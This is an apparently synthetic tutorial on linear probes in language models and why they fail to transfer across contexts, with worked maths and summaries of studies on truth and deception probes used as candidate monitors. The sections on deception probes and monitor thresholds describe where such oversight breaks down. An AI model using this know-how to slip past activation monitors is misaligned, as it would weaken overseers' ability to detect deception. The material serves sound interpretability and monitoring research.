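# Transferring linear probes across contexts in language models: when a decoder trained in one setting works in another

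## What a linear probe is, and what it means to move it

A linear probe is a simple decoder that reads a property off the internal state of a neural network, such as whether a statement is true or the birth year of the person a prompt mentions. Researchers run labelled examples through the network, record the numbers it computes along the way, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the labels without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. It is now a standard way to study large language models and a candidate for monitoring them while they run. But the labelled examples always come from a particular setting, and a probe that works well there can do badly on examples from another, sometimes worse than guessing.

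### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update that draws on earlier tokens and adds it to the token's vector. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as $r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}$, where $\ell$ is the layer number. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is written $h$ from here on. In Llama 2 13B it has 5,120 entries.

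A prompt of twenty tokens in a forty-layer model yields 800 activations, so whoever trains a probe has to choose which ones it reads. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses the last token of the name the question is about. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the punctuation mark that ends a statement, because swapping activations around that position changed whether the model labelled the statement true. Other groups average over many tokens. This choice is part of the probe and has to stay the same when the probe is used in another context.

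Each activation depends on all the text before it, so the same sentence produces different activations when different text precedes it. Here, "context" means the whole setting the activations come from, including the subject matter, wording, task, preceding conversation and dataset.

### The weighted sum

Given an activation with $d$ entries, the probe computes

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b = w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_d h_d + b.$$

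For example, if activations have two entries, a probe with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and constant $b = -1$ gives the activation $h = (3, 1)$ a score of $s(h) = 6 - 1 - 1 = 4$. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space. Moving $h$ along $w$ changes the score, but moving it any distance at right angles to $w$ does not. The points where $s(h) = 0$ form a flat boundary, and a yes/no probe assigns one class to each side. Changing $b$ shifts the boundary along $w$.

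A probe with several outputs has one row of weights for each, and the rows together form a projection matrix. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses such a probe to decode two numbers at once: the positions, in order of introduction, of an entity and of a relation in a short text.

### Three ways to find the weights

**Logistic regression** is the usual choice for yes/no labels. It squashes the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and picks $w$ and $b$ to maximise the total log-probability of the correct labels:

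$$\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big], \qquad y_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes this kind of probe as a statistics-based method because its objective concerns only the labels, not how the model arranges the property in space. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, many different $w$ separate the training data perfectly, so practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also rescale each entry to zero mean and unit variance before training. They apply the same rescaling to new samples, so the decoder also includes the source data's means and variances.

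**The difference of class means** needs no search at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

This vector, the difference between the two class means, is the concept direction of that context. The class means lie further apart along it than along any other direction. Unlike logistic regression, it does not depend on how individual points scatter around their means. Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical case in which truth runs along one direction and an unrelated feature runs along another that is not orthogonal to the first. If the feature varies independently of truth, it averages out and the difference of means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression instead tilts $w$ away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the feature, which improves classification on that dataset.

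One can add the tilt by hand by using the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the points around their class means. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction when there is infinite data and both classes have the same scatter. They use the tilted version only on test examples from the training dataset and the plain version everywhere else. That seems right, because the tilt is fitted to the scatter of the source data, which may differ in other datasets.

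**Partial least squares (PLS) regression** handles numeric targets such as years. Put the centred activations in a matrix $H$, one row per example, and the centred targets in $y$. PLS looks for the unit vector $u$ that maximises

$$\mathrm{cov}(Hu, y)^2 = \mathrm{corr}(Hu, y)^2 \cdot \mathrm{var}(Hu) \cdot \mathrm{var}(y),$$

so it favours directions that both track the target and carry a lot of the activations' variation. It then removes what that component accounts for, looks for the next one, and after $k$ rounds regresses $y$ on the $k$ components. The end product is still a weighted sum plus a constant. Principal component analysis, the more familiar tool, would look for variation alone and never see $y$. Ordinary least squares would look for fit alone, which is hopeless in this setting: Heinzerling and Inui have 1,000 entities per property against 5,120 entries, enough freedom to match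 almost any targets exactly. (Their targets, incidentally, are the numbers the model gives when asked, right or wrong.)

The methods are closely related. With yes/no labels and no rescaling of the entries, the first PLS direction is the difference of means.

### Scoring a probe

Suppose three true statements score 3, 1 and −1, and three false ones 0.5, −2 and −3.

*Accuracy at a fixed threshold* is the share of examples on the correct side of a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0, four of the six examples are on the correct side. Moving the cut-off to −1.5 raises that to five.

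*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Eight of the nine true–false pairs here are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score above positive ones.

*R²* is for numeric targets. It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the mean:

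$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

If a probe predicts 1905, 1920 and 1935 for people born in 1900, 1920 and 1940, its $R^2$ is $1 - 50/800 \approx 0.94$. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the mean birth year for everyone scores 0. A probe that does worse than that scores below 0, with no lower limit. Heinzerling and Inui reach 0.91 for birth years with seven PLS components, and only 0.43 for the elevation of places.

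The choice of measure matters more after a probe is moved to a new setting, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change AUROC but can make the other two measures much worse. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC partly because they find no threshold that is comparable between training-like data and new data. That is a fair reason in research, but a deployed monitor that raises alarms needs a threshold.

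### Freezing and refitting

In the basic transfer experiment, researchers fit a probe on the source context and freeze its weights, constant, layer, token position and any rescaling. They then test the frozen probe on labelled activations from the target context. For comparison, they fit a fresh probe on some of the target's labelled examples and test it on the rest, ideally the same examples used to test the frozen probe. Marks and Tegmark include a comparison of this kind, an "oracle baseline" that fits logistic regression on the test dataset itself.

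A bad score from a frozen probe is almost impossible to interpret without a probe refitted in the target context. The model may not represent the property there at all, or it may represent it well but along a direction or around a centre that the old weights miss. If a refitted linear probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the information is present in linear form and the old weights don't fit the new context. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) likewise notes, after one of its own transfer failures, that a failed frozen probe does not establish that the information is unrecoverable.

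*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that predict how reliable a model's answer is. It scores them by prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ordering of answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. Averaged over two models and three question-answering datasets, a linear probe scored 0.52 when its training data came from the test dataset. It scored 0.24 when trained on a mixture of other datasets and 0.26 when trained only on data from a different task. The test questions were the same throughout, so harder questions cannot explain the drop. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain information about correctness, but that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one distribution to another.

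Their results also show that the fitting procedure matters. The linear probe above was fitted by gradient descent. Solving the least-squares problem exactly, with the same formula for the probe, gave 0.39 on the home dataset, a quarter lower than gradient descent. Away from the home dataset, the exact solution scored 0.12 after training on the mixture, half as high as gradient descent, and 0.05 after training on the different task, about a fifth as high.

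When both probes do badly, the comparison is less informative. The property may be absent at that layer, it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or the target data may carry little information about it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) isolates the last possibility using small transformers trained on a statistical task where the best achievable R² can be calculated. After a shift in the data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best achievable R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Before the shift, the probe recovered 78% of the range between what the simplest inputs already predict and the best achievable R². After the shift it recovered 82%, so the drop in the probe's R² need not mean that the representation was damaged.

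A refitted probe can exploit quirks of the target dataset that have nothing to do with the concept. When it does, the gap between its score and the frozen probe's score overstates how far the concept's direction has moved. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also warns that its frozen and refitted curves use different subsets of examples, so comparisons between them are descriptive rather than paired.

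### Why anyone wants this to work

One practical reason to move a probe between settings is that labels are mostly missing for the cases a monitor should catch. An AI developer cannot easily collect a thousand confirmed examples of a model really deceiving its users, so researchers stage the deception and hope the probe also works on real cases. Bajwa and Poesio take 306 true facts, have the assistant state each one after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, cut off the last five words, and train probes to distinguish the two conditions. On held-out facts from the same construction, three of their five probes reach an AUROC of 1.000. On a separate set of role-played scenarios, where a character has an incentive to lie and the reply itself is honest or deceptive, the best of the five reaches 0.706. Model size may explain part of this drop, since they cite 0.964 on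 the same scenarios for a similar probe on a model with 70 billion parameters, while theirs has 8 billion. The problem also arises in production systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of several turns.

Transfer also gives evidence about what a probe has learned. Any labelled dataset contains features that correlate with the label, and a probe can score well by using them. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for language proficiency were applied to new collections of learners' writing, and argues that the probes relied on features such as language and topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests for this by fitting probes for answer correctness on each of three datasets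 and applying them, without retraining, to the other two. On a Llama model, the average margin over always guessing the more common label fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. On a Gemma model, the margin became negative, which suggests those probes had learned dataset-specific content.

Successful transfer is weaker evidence that a probe detects the intended property if both contexts share a correlate of that property. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on text that was neither true nor false, but had likely or unlikely final words. These probes accurately classified true and false Spanish translations, where the probability the model assigns to a statement has a 0.95 correlation with its truth. The same probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated, so the translation result alone would have wrongly suggested that they detected truth.

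Saurez and colleagues give a theoretical argument that transfer ought to work. The parts of a transformer communicate largely through fixed linear maps, which apply the same weights whatever the text. If one such map reads a feature in every context, then it computes $w \cdot h$ with the same $w$ each time, and the feature must lie along directions that do not depend on context. This inference is valid, but it assumes most of its conclusion, because their definition of a "communicable" feature requires one linear readout that recovers it in all contexts. It is still in doubt whether truth or deception is such a feature. Even if the universal $w$ exists, a probe fitted on one context need not find it, since many other weightings separate the same training examples equally well.

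## Three ways a change of context breaks a linear decoder

A frozen probe computes the same weighted sum in every context, so it fails in a new context because the activations have changed. For a property with two classes, this can happen in three basic ways. In an offset, all activations shift by the same vector. In a turn, the concept direction changes and may reverse. In a merger, the two classes move closer together relative to their scatter until no boundary separates them. A real change of context can combine all three. They need different remedies, and adding a constant vector to the activations repairs only an offset.

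### A worked example

Suppose activations have two entries, and the probe has weights $w = (1, 0.5)$ and constant $b = 0$. In the source context every true statement has the activation (1, 0) and every false one has (−1, 0), so these points are also the class means. The scores are 1 and −1, and a cut-off at 0 gives perfect accuracy. To get an R² as well, let the numeric targets be +1 for true and −1 for false. The same probe then gives these results in four target contexts:

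| Target context | True | False | Scores | Accuracy | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1, −1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Offset | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) | 3, 1 | 50% | 1 | −3 |
| Reversed | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1, 1 | 0% | 0 | −3 |
| Merged | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

The offset raises the second entry by 4 for every statement. That entry has a weight of 0.5, so every score rises by 2, from 1 to 3 for true statements and from −1 to 1 for false ones. Both scores are now positive, so the probe labels every statement true. The AUROC stays at 1 because true statements still score above false ones. Each score is 2 above its correct value, so $R^2 = 1 - (4+4)/(1+1) = -3$. Subtracting (0, 4) from every activation in the target context returns the scores to 1 and −1, which restores both accuracy and R².

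The reversal also gives an R² of −3. On R² alone, a probe that only needs a new constant looks the same as a probe whose direction is backwards. AUROC tells them apart, with 1 for the offset and 0 for the reversal. No offset helps a reversed probe. A large enough constant would push all the scores to one side of the cut-off and raise accuracy from 0 to 50%, but false statements would still outrank true ones. Flipping the sign of $w$ would fix everything, provided someone has target labels to show that it needs flipping. (This is not a purely theoretical worry, since experiments on conversations have found reversals in real language models.)

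After a complete merger, a refitted probe does no better than the frozen one, but after an offset or a reversal it separates the classes perfectly. If the frozen probe has a high AUROC but poor accuracy, this suggests an offset. If its AUROC is low but the refitted probe's is good, this suggests that the direction separating the classes has turned.

Most turns are partial, and how much they harm the decoder depends on the angle between $w$ and the new concept direction. Here $w$ is 27° from the source's concept direction, so a clockwise turn of 63° brings the angle to 90° and leaves both classes with the same score. An anticlockwise turn has to reach 117° to do the same.

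### What a constant vector can repair

Let $d$ be any vector, added to every activation from one target context. The new scores are

$$s(h + d) = w \cdot (h + d) + b = s(h) + w \cdot d.$$

Every score shifts by the same amount, $c = w \cdot d$, whatever $h$ is. For a probe with one output, adding a vector to the activations therefore has the same effect as changing the constant $b$. Only the part of $d$ that lies along $w$ affects the scores. In the example, adding (−2, 0) would correct the scores just as well as adding (0, −4), and an offset of (−2, 4) would leave them unchanged because $w \cdot (-2, 4) = 0$. If the probe has several outputs and a projection matrix $W$, each output shifts by its own constant, the matching entry of $Wd$, which can change which output is largest for a given activation.

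AUROC depends only on whether $s(h^+) - s(h^-)$ is positive for each pair of a positive and a negative example, and $c$ cancels from that difference. The correlation between scores and targets also stays the same, because its formula subtracts the mean score. No choice of $d$ can improve either measure within that context.

Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can change, since the shift carries scores across the cut-off. R² can change as well, and it is possible to work out by how much. Write $e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ for the errors before the shift and $\bar{e}$ for their average. After the shift, the sum of squared errors is

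$$\sum_i (e_i - c)^2 = \sum_i (e_i - \bar{e})^2 + n(\bar{e} - c)^2.$$

The best shift is $c = \bar{e}$, which removes the average error and leaves the variation around it. In the offset example, both errors are −2, so a shift of −2 removes them completely. In the reversed example, the errors are 2 and −2, which average to 0, so the best shift is 0 and both errors remain.

Even the best shift can leave R² below zero. Let $r$ be the correlation between predictions and targets, and let $k$ be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the targets. The highest R² that a shift can reach is $2kr - k^2$. If a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the targets but twice their standard deviation, the best possible R² is −0.8. Improving on this requires scaling the predictions down, which adding a vector can't do.

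All this holds for one context at a time. Researchers often pool examples from several contexts and calculate a single AUROC, which also compares positives from one context with negatives from another. Shifting each context by a different vector changes those cross-context comparisons. Pooling the source context with the offset context above gives scores of 1 and 3 for true statements and −1 and 1 for false ones. One of the four true-false pairs is a tie, which counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.875. Subtracting (0, 4) from the offset context alone raises it to 1.

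Pooling can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose that 90% of the examples in context A are positive and every example there scores 1, while 10% of the examples in an equally large context B are positive and every example there scores 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although the probe only identifies the context and has an AUROC of 0.5 within each one. Removing the offset between A and B would lower the pooled AUROC to 0.5, matching the probe's performance within each context. A rise or fall in pooled AUROC after a correction is therefore hard to interpret without the AUROC for each context.

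### The cost of a turn

So far every class has been a single point. Once the activations scatter, a partial turn costs accuracy gradually, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for the cost. In their running example the concept is shape (square or circle) and the two contexts are colours (red and blue). Let $u_S$ be the concept direction in the source context and $u_T$ the one in the target. Their measure of alignment is the cosine between the two:

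$$\alpha = \frac{u_S \cdot u_T}{\|u_S\| \, \|u_T\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between a concept's directions in two contexts is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

The formula is easiest to derive when both target classes have the same isotropic normal scatter, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The probe is the source's concept direction scaled to unit length, $\hat{w} = u_S / \|u_S\|$. Write $m$ for the midpoint between the two target class means and $y = \pm 1$ for the label. A target activation is then

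$$h = m + \tfrac{y}{2}\, u_T + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the scatter. Put the cut-off at the target's own midpoint by scoring $h - m$ instead of $h$:

$$\hat{w} \cdot (h - m) = \tfrac{y}{2}\, \hat{w} \cdot u_T + \hat{w} \cdot \varepsilon = \tfrac{y}{2}\, \|u_T\| \alpha + \hat{w} \cdot \varepsilon.$$

Because $\hat{w}$ has unit length, $\hat{w} \cdot \varepsilon$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probe misclassifies a positive example when this noise falls below $-\|u_T\|\alpha/2$. By symmetry, negative examples have the same error rate, so

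$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_T\|\, \alpha}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. If the class means are $4\sigma$ apart, perfect alignment gives an error rate of 2.3%. An alignment of 0.5 gives 15.9%, an alignment of 0 gives 50%, and a full reversal gives 97.7%.

Yang and colleagues give a more general version of the result, in which the scatter may differ between directions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along $\hat{w}$. The error rate is approximate if the projected scores are only roughly normal. When they trained a deep network on synthetic data, the formula closely tracked the measured transfer error.

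The formula depends only on the product of alignment and class separation. Halving the distance between the classes while keeping the alignment perfect also gives an error rate of 15.9%, so the frozen probe's error rate isn't enough to tell whether the direction has partly turned or the classes have partly merged. Refitting the probe separates the two cases, because the refitted probe's error rate depends on the class separation and not on $\alpha$.

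The offset is missing from the formula because the midpoint cut-off removes it. Finding that midpoint takes labels from the target context, or at least equal numbers of both classes, so that the overall mean coincides with it. With the source's cut-off instead, let $\delta$ be the distance between the source and target midpoints along $\hat{w}$. For equally common classes the error rate becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_T\|\alpha/2 + \delta}{\sigma}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_T\|\alpha/2 - \delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

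With classes $4\sigma$ apart and perfect alignment, an offset of $\delta = 2\sigma$ raises the error rate from 2.3% to 25%. Under the same assumptions, the AUROC is $\Phi\big(\|u_T\|\alpha/(\sqrt{2}\sigma)\big)$, which does not depend on $\delta$, as follows from the constant-offset rule.

With two classes and two contexts there are four class means, and Yang and colleagues split them into parts that match offsets and turns. Let $s = \pm 1$ stand for shape and $c = \pm 1$ for colour. Then

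$$\mu_{s,c} = \mu_0 + s\,\mu_S + c\,\mu_C + sc\,\mu_{SC}.$$

The term $c\,\mu_C$ moves both shapes together when the colour changes, which is an offset. The interaction term $sc\,\mu_{SC}$ changes the concept direction itself, which is $2(\mu_S + \mu_{SC})$ for red and $2(\mu_S - \mu_{SC})$ for blue. If these parts are orthogonal to each other, the alignment is

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\mu_S\|^2 - \|\mu_{SC}\|^2}{\|\mu_S\|^2 + \|\mu_{SC}\|^2}.$$

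An interaction a third as long as the shared part gives an alignment of 0.8, one of equal length gives 0, and a longer one makes the alignment negative. But the orthogonality assumption makes the two classes equally far apart in both contexts, which excludes mergers. If the interaction is parallel to $\mu_S$, it pushes the classes apart in one colour and together in the other, and $\alpha$ stays at 1 as long as the interaction is shorter than $\mu_S$.

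Training does not always bring $\alpha$ close to 1. In the simplified linear network that Yang and colleagues solve exactly, training ends with perfect alignment if either the inputs or the training targets contain no interaction between the two factors. Clean labels for each factor meet that condition, but next-token prediction may not, so the result does not guarantee perfect alignment in a language model. In an image network they trained, $\alpha$ levelled off well below 1.

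They also tried to raise alignment in the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Their theory implies that two common types of nonlinear function weaken alignment, so they replaced the nonlinear function in the block just before the recorded activations with one that passes its input through unchanged. They tested 18 concepts like English–Spanish, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Alignment rose for all 18, and probe transfer improved or stayed level for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. These results fit the formula but are only a weak test of it, because the replacement may also have changed the separation and scatter of the classes.

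### Cross-condition generalisation and parallelism

Neuroscientists ask the same question about brain recordings, and two of their measures are now used in work on language models. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is a frozen probe's accuracy under conditions absent from its training data. The parallelism score is the cosine between the concept directions in two conditions (the same as $\alpha$), or the average over pairs when there are more than two. Offsets, turns and mergers can all lower CCGP, but only turns affect the parallelism score. Researchers usually report both alongside ordinary decoding accuracy, which comes from training and testing under the same conditions and so corresponds to the accuracy of the refitted probe.

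Accurate ordinary decoding does not guarantee high CCGP. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that learning did not significantly change how accurately shape could be decoded from neural activity, but it improved decoding across different sets of stimuli. The shape information was present from the start, and learning made its format more consistent across the sets. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen had a CCGP of 0.73 for prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for prey they had not. Both values were far from those for shuffled labels, so 0.32 indicates a reversed direction rather than missing information. The study also notes that a decoder may fail to transfer even when a linear map exists from one set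 of activity to another, because the map need not preserve the decoder's direction.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied these measures to eleven open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models played a text game with four nonsense words, such as "baf". On each trial one word appears, the model answers "left" or "right", and the prompt then gives the correct response and its reward. A hidden rule sets the correct answer for each word, and after 15 to 32 trials it flips without notice, reversing all four answers. A model that has learned this structure can then use one error to correct its answers for the other three words, instead of having to relearn each word separately.

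Zeng and Wang generated 30 sessions per model and discarded those in which the model had not reliably learned the rule before the rule flipped. They classed a session as "inference present" if the model's accuracy on the next new word after the first post-flip trial was significantly above chance. Only 16.2% of the remaining sessions qualified. They then recorded activations just before the model's answer.

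They call the hidden rule the "context", but here the decoder reads the rule and has to transfer across words. They trained the decoder to identify the rule on trials with two of the words and tested it on trials with the other two. For comparison, they trained decoders to tell two words apart under one rule and tested them under the other.

| Property decoded | Sessions | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | Parallelism |
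|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule, across words | Inference absent | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.407 |
| Hidden rule, across words | Inference present | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.495 |
| Word identity, across rules | Inference absent | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| Word identity, across rules | Inference present | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.966 |

Word identity transfers almost perfectly in both kinds of session. The hidden rule is easier to decode and transfers better when the model is making the inference. The effect was strongest in the upper third of the layers, where CCGP for the rule rose from 0.814 to 0.916. A second analysis grouped the trials into eight conditions by rule, response and outcome, and examined all 35 ways of splitting them into two groups of four. CCGP for the rule was again higher in inference-present sessions, by 0.090, and parallelism was higher by 0.081.

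A parallelism score of 0.495 corresponds to an angle of about 60°, yet Zeng and Wang measured a CCGP of 0.850, just below the decoding accuracy of 0.862. Under isotropic scatter, the alignment formula would predict a CCGP of only about 0.70 from that decoding accuracy. The comparison is rough because their figures are averages over models, sessions and layers. Part of the gap may also arise because a decoder trained on two words averages their directions, which brings it closer to the direction for a third. Either way, a modest parallelism score is not enough to predict that a probe will fail.

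Higher parallelism does not guarantee a smaller drop in accuracy across contexts either. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on transcripts of the game, the share of inference-present sessions rose to 76.1% and parallelism for the rule rose from 0.481 to 0.638. Decoding accuracy rose from 0.750 to 0.869 but CCGP only from 0.591 to 0.666, so the gap widened from 0.159 to 0.203. In another experiment, they trained only on the geometry, using a training loss that rewards parallel concept directions for rule, response and outcome. This raised the share of inference-present sessions from 16.2% to 43.2%, which is better evidence than a correlation that the geometry matters to the model's behaviour.

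### Why probe weights differ from the class-mean difference

The alignment formula assumes that the probe's weights are the source's concept direction. Logistic regression generally tilts away from that direction to cancel noise, as in Marks and Tegmark's hypothetical case. In the worked example, the weight of 0.5 on the second entry looks arbitrary, since the class means do not differ there. Noise can explain it. Suppose that source activations have the form

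$$h = (\pm 1 - 0.5\,n + m,\; n),$$

where $n$ is normal noise with standard deviation 1 and $m$ is independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The second entry carries no information about truth, but it equals the noise that contaminates the first. Adding half of it cancels $n$ and leaves a score of $\pm 1 + m$, with an error rate of 2.3%. A probe that uses the concept direction, (2, 0), ignores the second entry and makes errors on 7.9% of examples. With enough data, logistic regression finds the direction of (1, 0.5).

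In another target context, $n$ enters the first entry with the opposite sign, so that $h = (\pm 1 + 0.5\,n + m,\; n)$. The class means have not moved. The frozen logistic probe now adds noise instead of cancelling it, and its error rate rises to 18.6%, while the concept direction still gives 7.9%. Refitting the probe would change its second weight to −0.5 and return its error rate to 2.3%. Someone who saw only the frozen and refitted scores could mistake this for a turn, although the concept direction has not changed. The probe's noise-cancelling weight also made it sensitive to the offset of (0, 4), which would not have affected the concept direction's scores. An offset along the first entry would shift those scores too.

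The gap between the two vectors is large in real probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied activations from models that were reasoning step by step. They copied each activation into a second run of the model, prompted to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that run gave the correct answer. They fitted 150 logistic probes for this label, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen 2.5 7B.

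For each probe, they compared the weight vector $w$ with the class-mean difference and with the activation pattern $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ here is the covariance of the activations. Multiplying by the covariance shows how the activations vary with the probe's score, and so undoes the noise cancelling. The pattern and the class-mean difference were nearly identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, an angle of more than 70° in both models.

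The probe weights were also less stable than the class-mean difference. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two most dissimilar versions. The median cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.82 for Llama (about 35°) and 0.84 for Qwen (about 33°). For the class-mean difference it was 0.99 (about 8°). Any two versions share about three quarters of their training questions, so a fairly small change in the data changes the direction of the weights a lot.

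The effect of this instability on transfer is less clear. Weights can differ widely along directions in which the activations barely vary, with little effect on the scores, so some comparisons of probes weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations. The near-identical patterns suggest that much of the instability is harmless in this way, at least within the source context. It would affect the scores in the target context if the activations there do vary along those directions.

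Mehrafarin and Konstas also applied each task's logistic probe to the other 24 tasks. At the layers they focus on, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66 for Llama and from 0.80 to 0.63 for Qwen. They calculated AUROC separately for each target task, so an offset between tasks cannot explain these drops. Rotated concept directions, weaker separation or noise that no longer cancels could still explain them. They did not report this test for the class-mean difference, so its greater stability within a task is not yet evidence that it would transfer better.

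## Truth probes across subjects, sentence forms and tasks

Researchers have tried to decode truth across contexts more often than any other property, and they disagree about the outcome. Some report a single direction that separates true from false statements on almost any subject, while others report a different direction for each task and little transfer between tasks. Part of the disagreement arises because the term "truth probe" covers probes for different properties. Some detect whether a statement in the prompt is true, some detect whether the model's answer to a question is correct, and some detect whether the model is asserting what it believes. These properties often coincide, but a probe for one need not work for another.

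### Why the word "not" broke early probes

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from true and false statements, and it correctly classified many statements about subjects missing from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested this kind of classifier on statements containing the word "not", and it failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not beyond them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of accuracy on statements containing "not" at roughly 20%.

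Marks and Tegmark suggested that such a feature might be the close association between terms like Paris and France, which a model may represent whenever a sentence pairs them. This association goes with truth in "The city of Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "The city of Paris is not in France". A probe fitted only on affirmative sentences picks up a mixture of truth and association. Training on statements together with their opposites should cancel the association, and this did improve accuracy on other datasets. Probes trained on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" reached over 95% accuracy on translations of Spanish words, in both the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

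Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation. They approximate the activation of a statement from dataset $i$ as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean activation, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ is a polarity-sensitive one, which points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. It has the same role as the interaction term in Yang and colleagues' account of shapes and colours.

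A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has weights proportional to $t_G + t_P$. As in their account, transfer to negated statements fails once $t_P$ is as long as $t_G$, and the ranking reverses if it is longer. For example, let $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, k)$, subtract each dataset's mean, and use the weights $w = (1, k)$:

| $k$ | Affirmative: true, false | Negated: true, false | Result on negated statements |
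|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25, −1.25 | 0.75, −0.75 | Correct |
| 1 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | No separation |
| 2 | 5, −5 | −3, 3 | Reversed |

If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels from the difference of means. The weights are then proportional to $(1, 0)$, so every true statement gets a positive score and every false one gets a negative score, for any $k$.

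Bürger and colleagues fitted the vectors $t_G$ and $t_P$ by least squares on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while the AUROC along $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. After the researchers averaged out topic and other variation unrelated to truth, two dimensions accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variation. German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" added no significant third dimension. Other models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families showed a similar pattern.

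Activations also contain information about truth outside these two dimensions. When Bürger and colleagues removed both dimensions from the activations for statements about cities, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth.

Affirmative and negated statements are also offset from each other, so they need slightly different cut-offs. Bürger and colleagues' classifier handles this by reading a statement's polarity as well as its position along $t_G$. On held-out topics, it was about as accurate as logistic regression (93.9% against 94.6%). It did better than logistic regression on replies that Llama 3 8B wrote in role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. There the classifier reached 93.8%, the difference of means 90.5%,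 and logistic regression 79%. That test used only 104 replies, which one author had judged to be unambiguous lies or truths.

### The same probe at different layers

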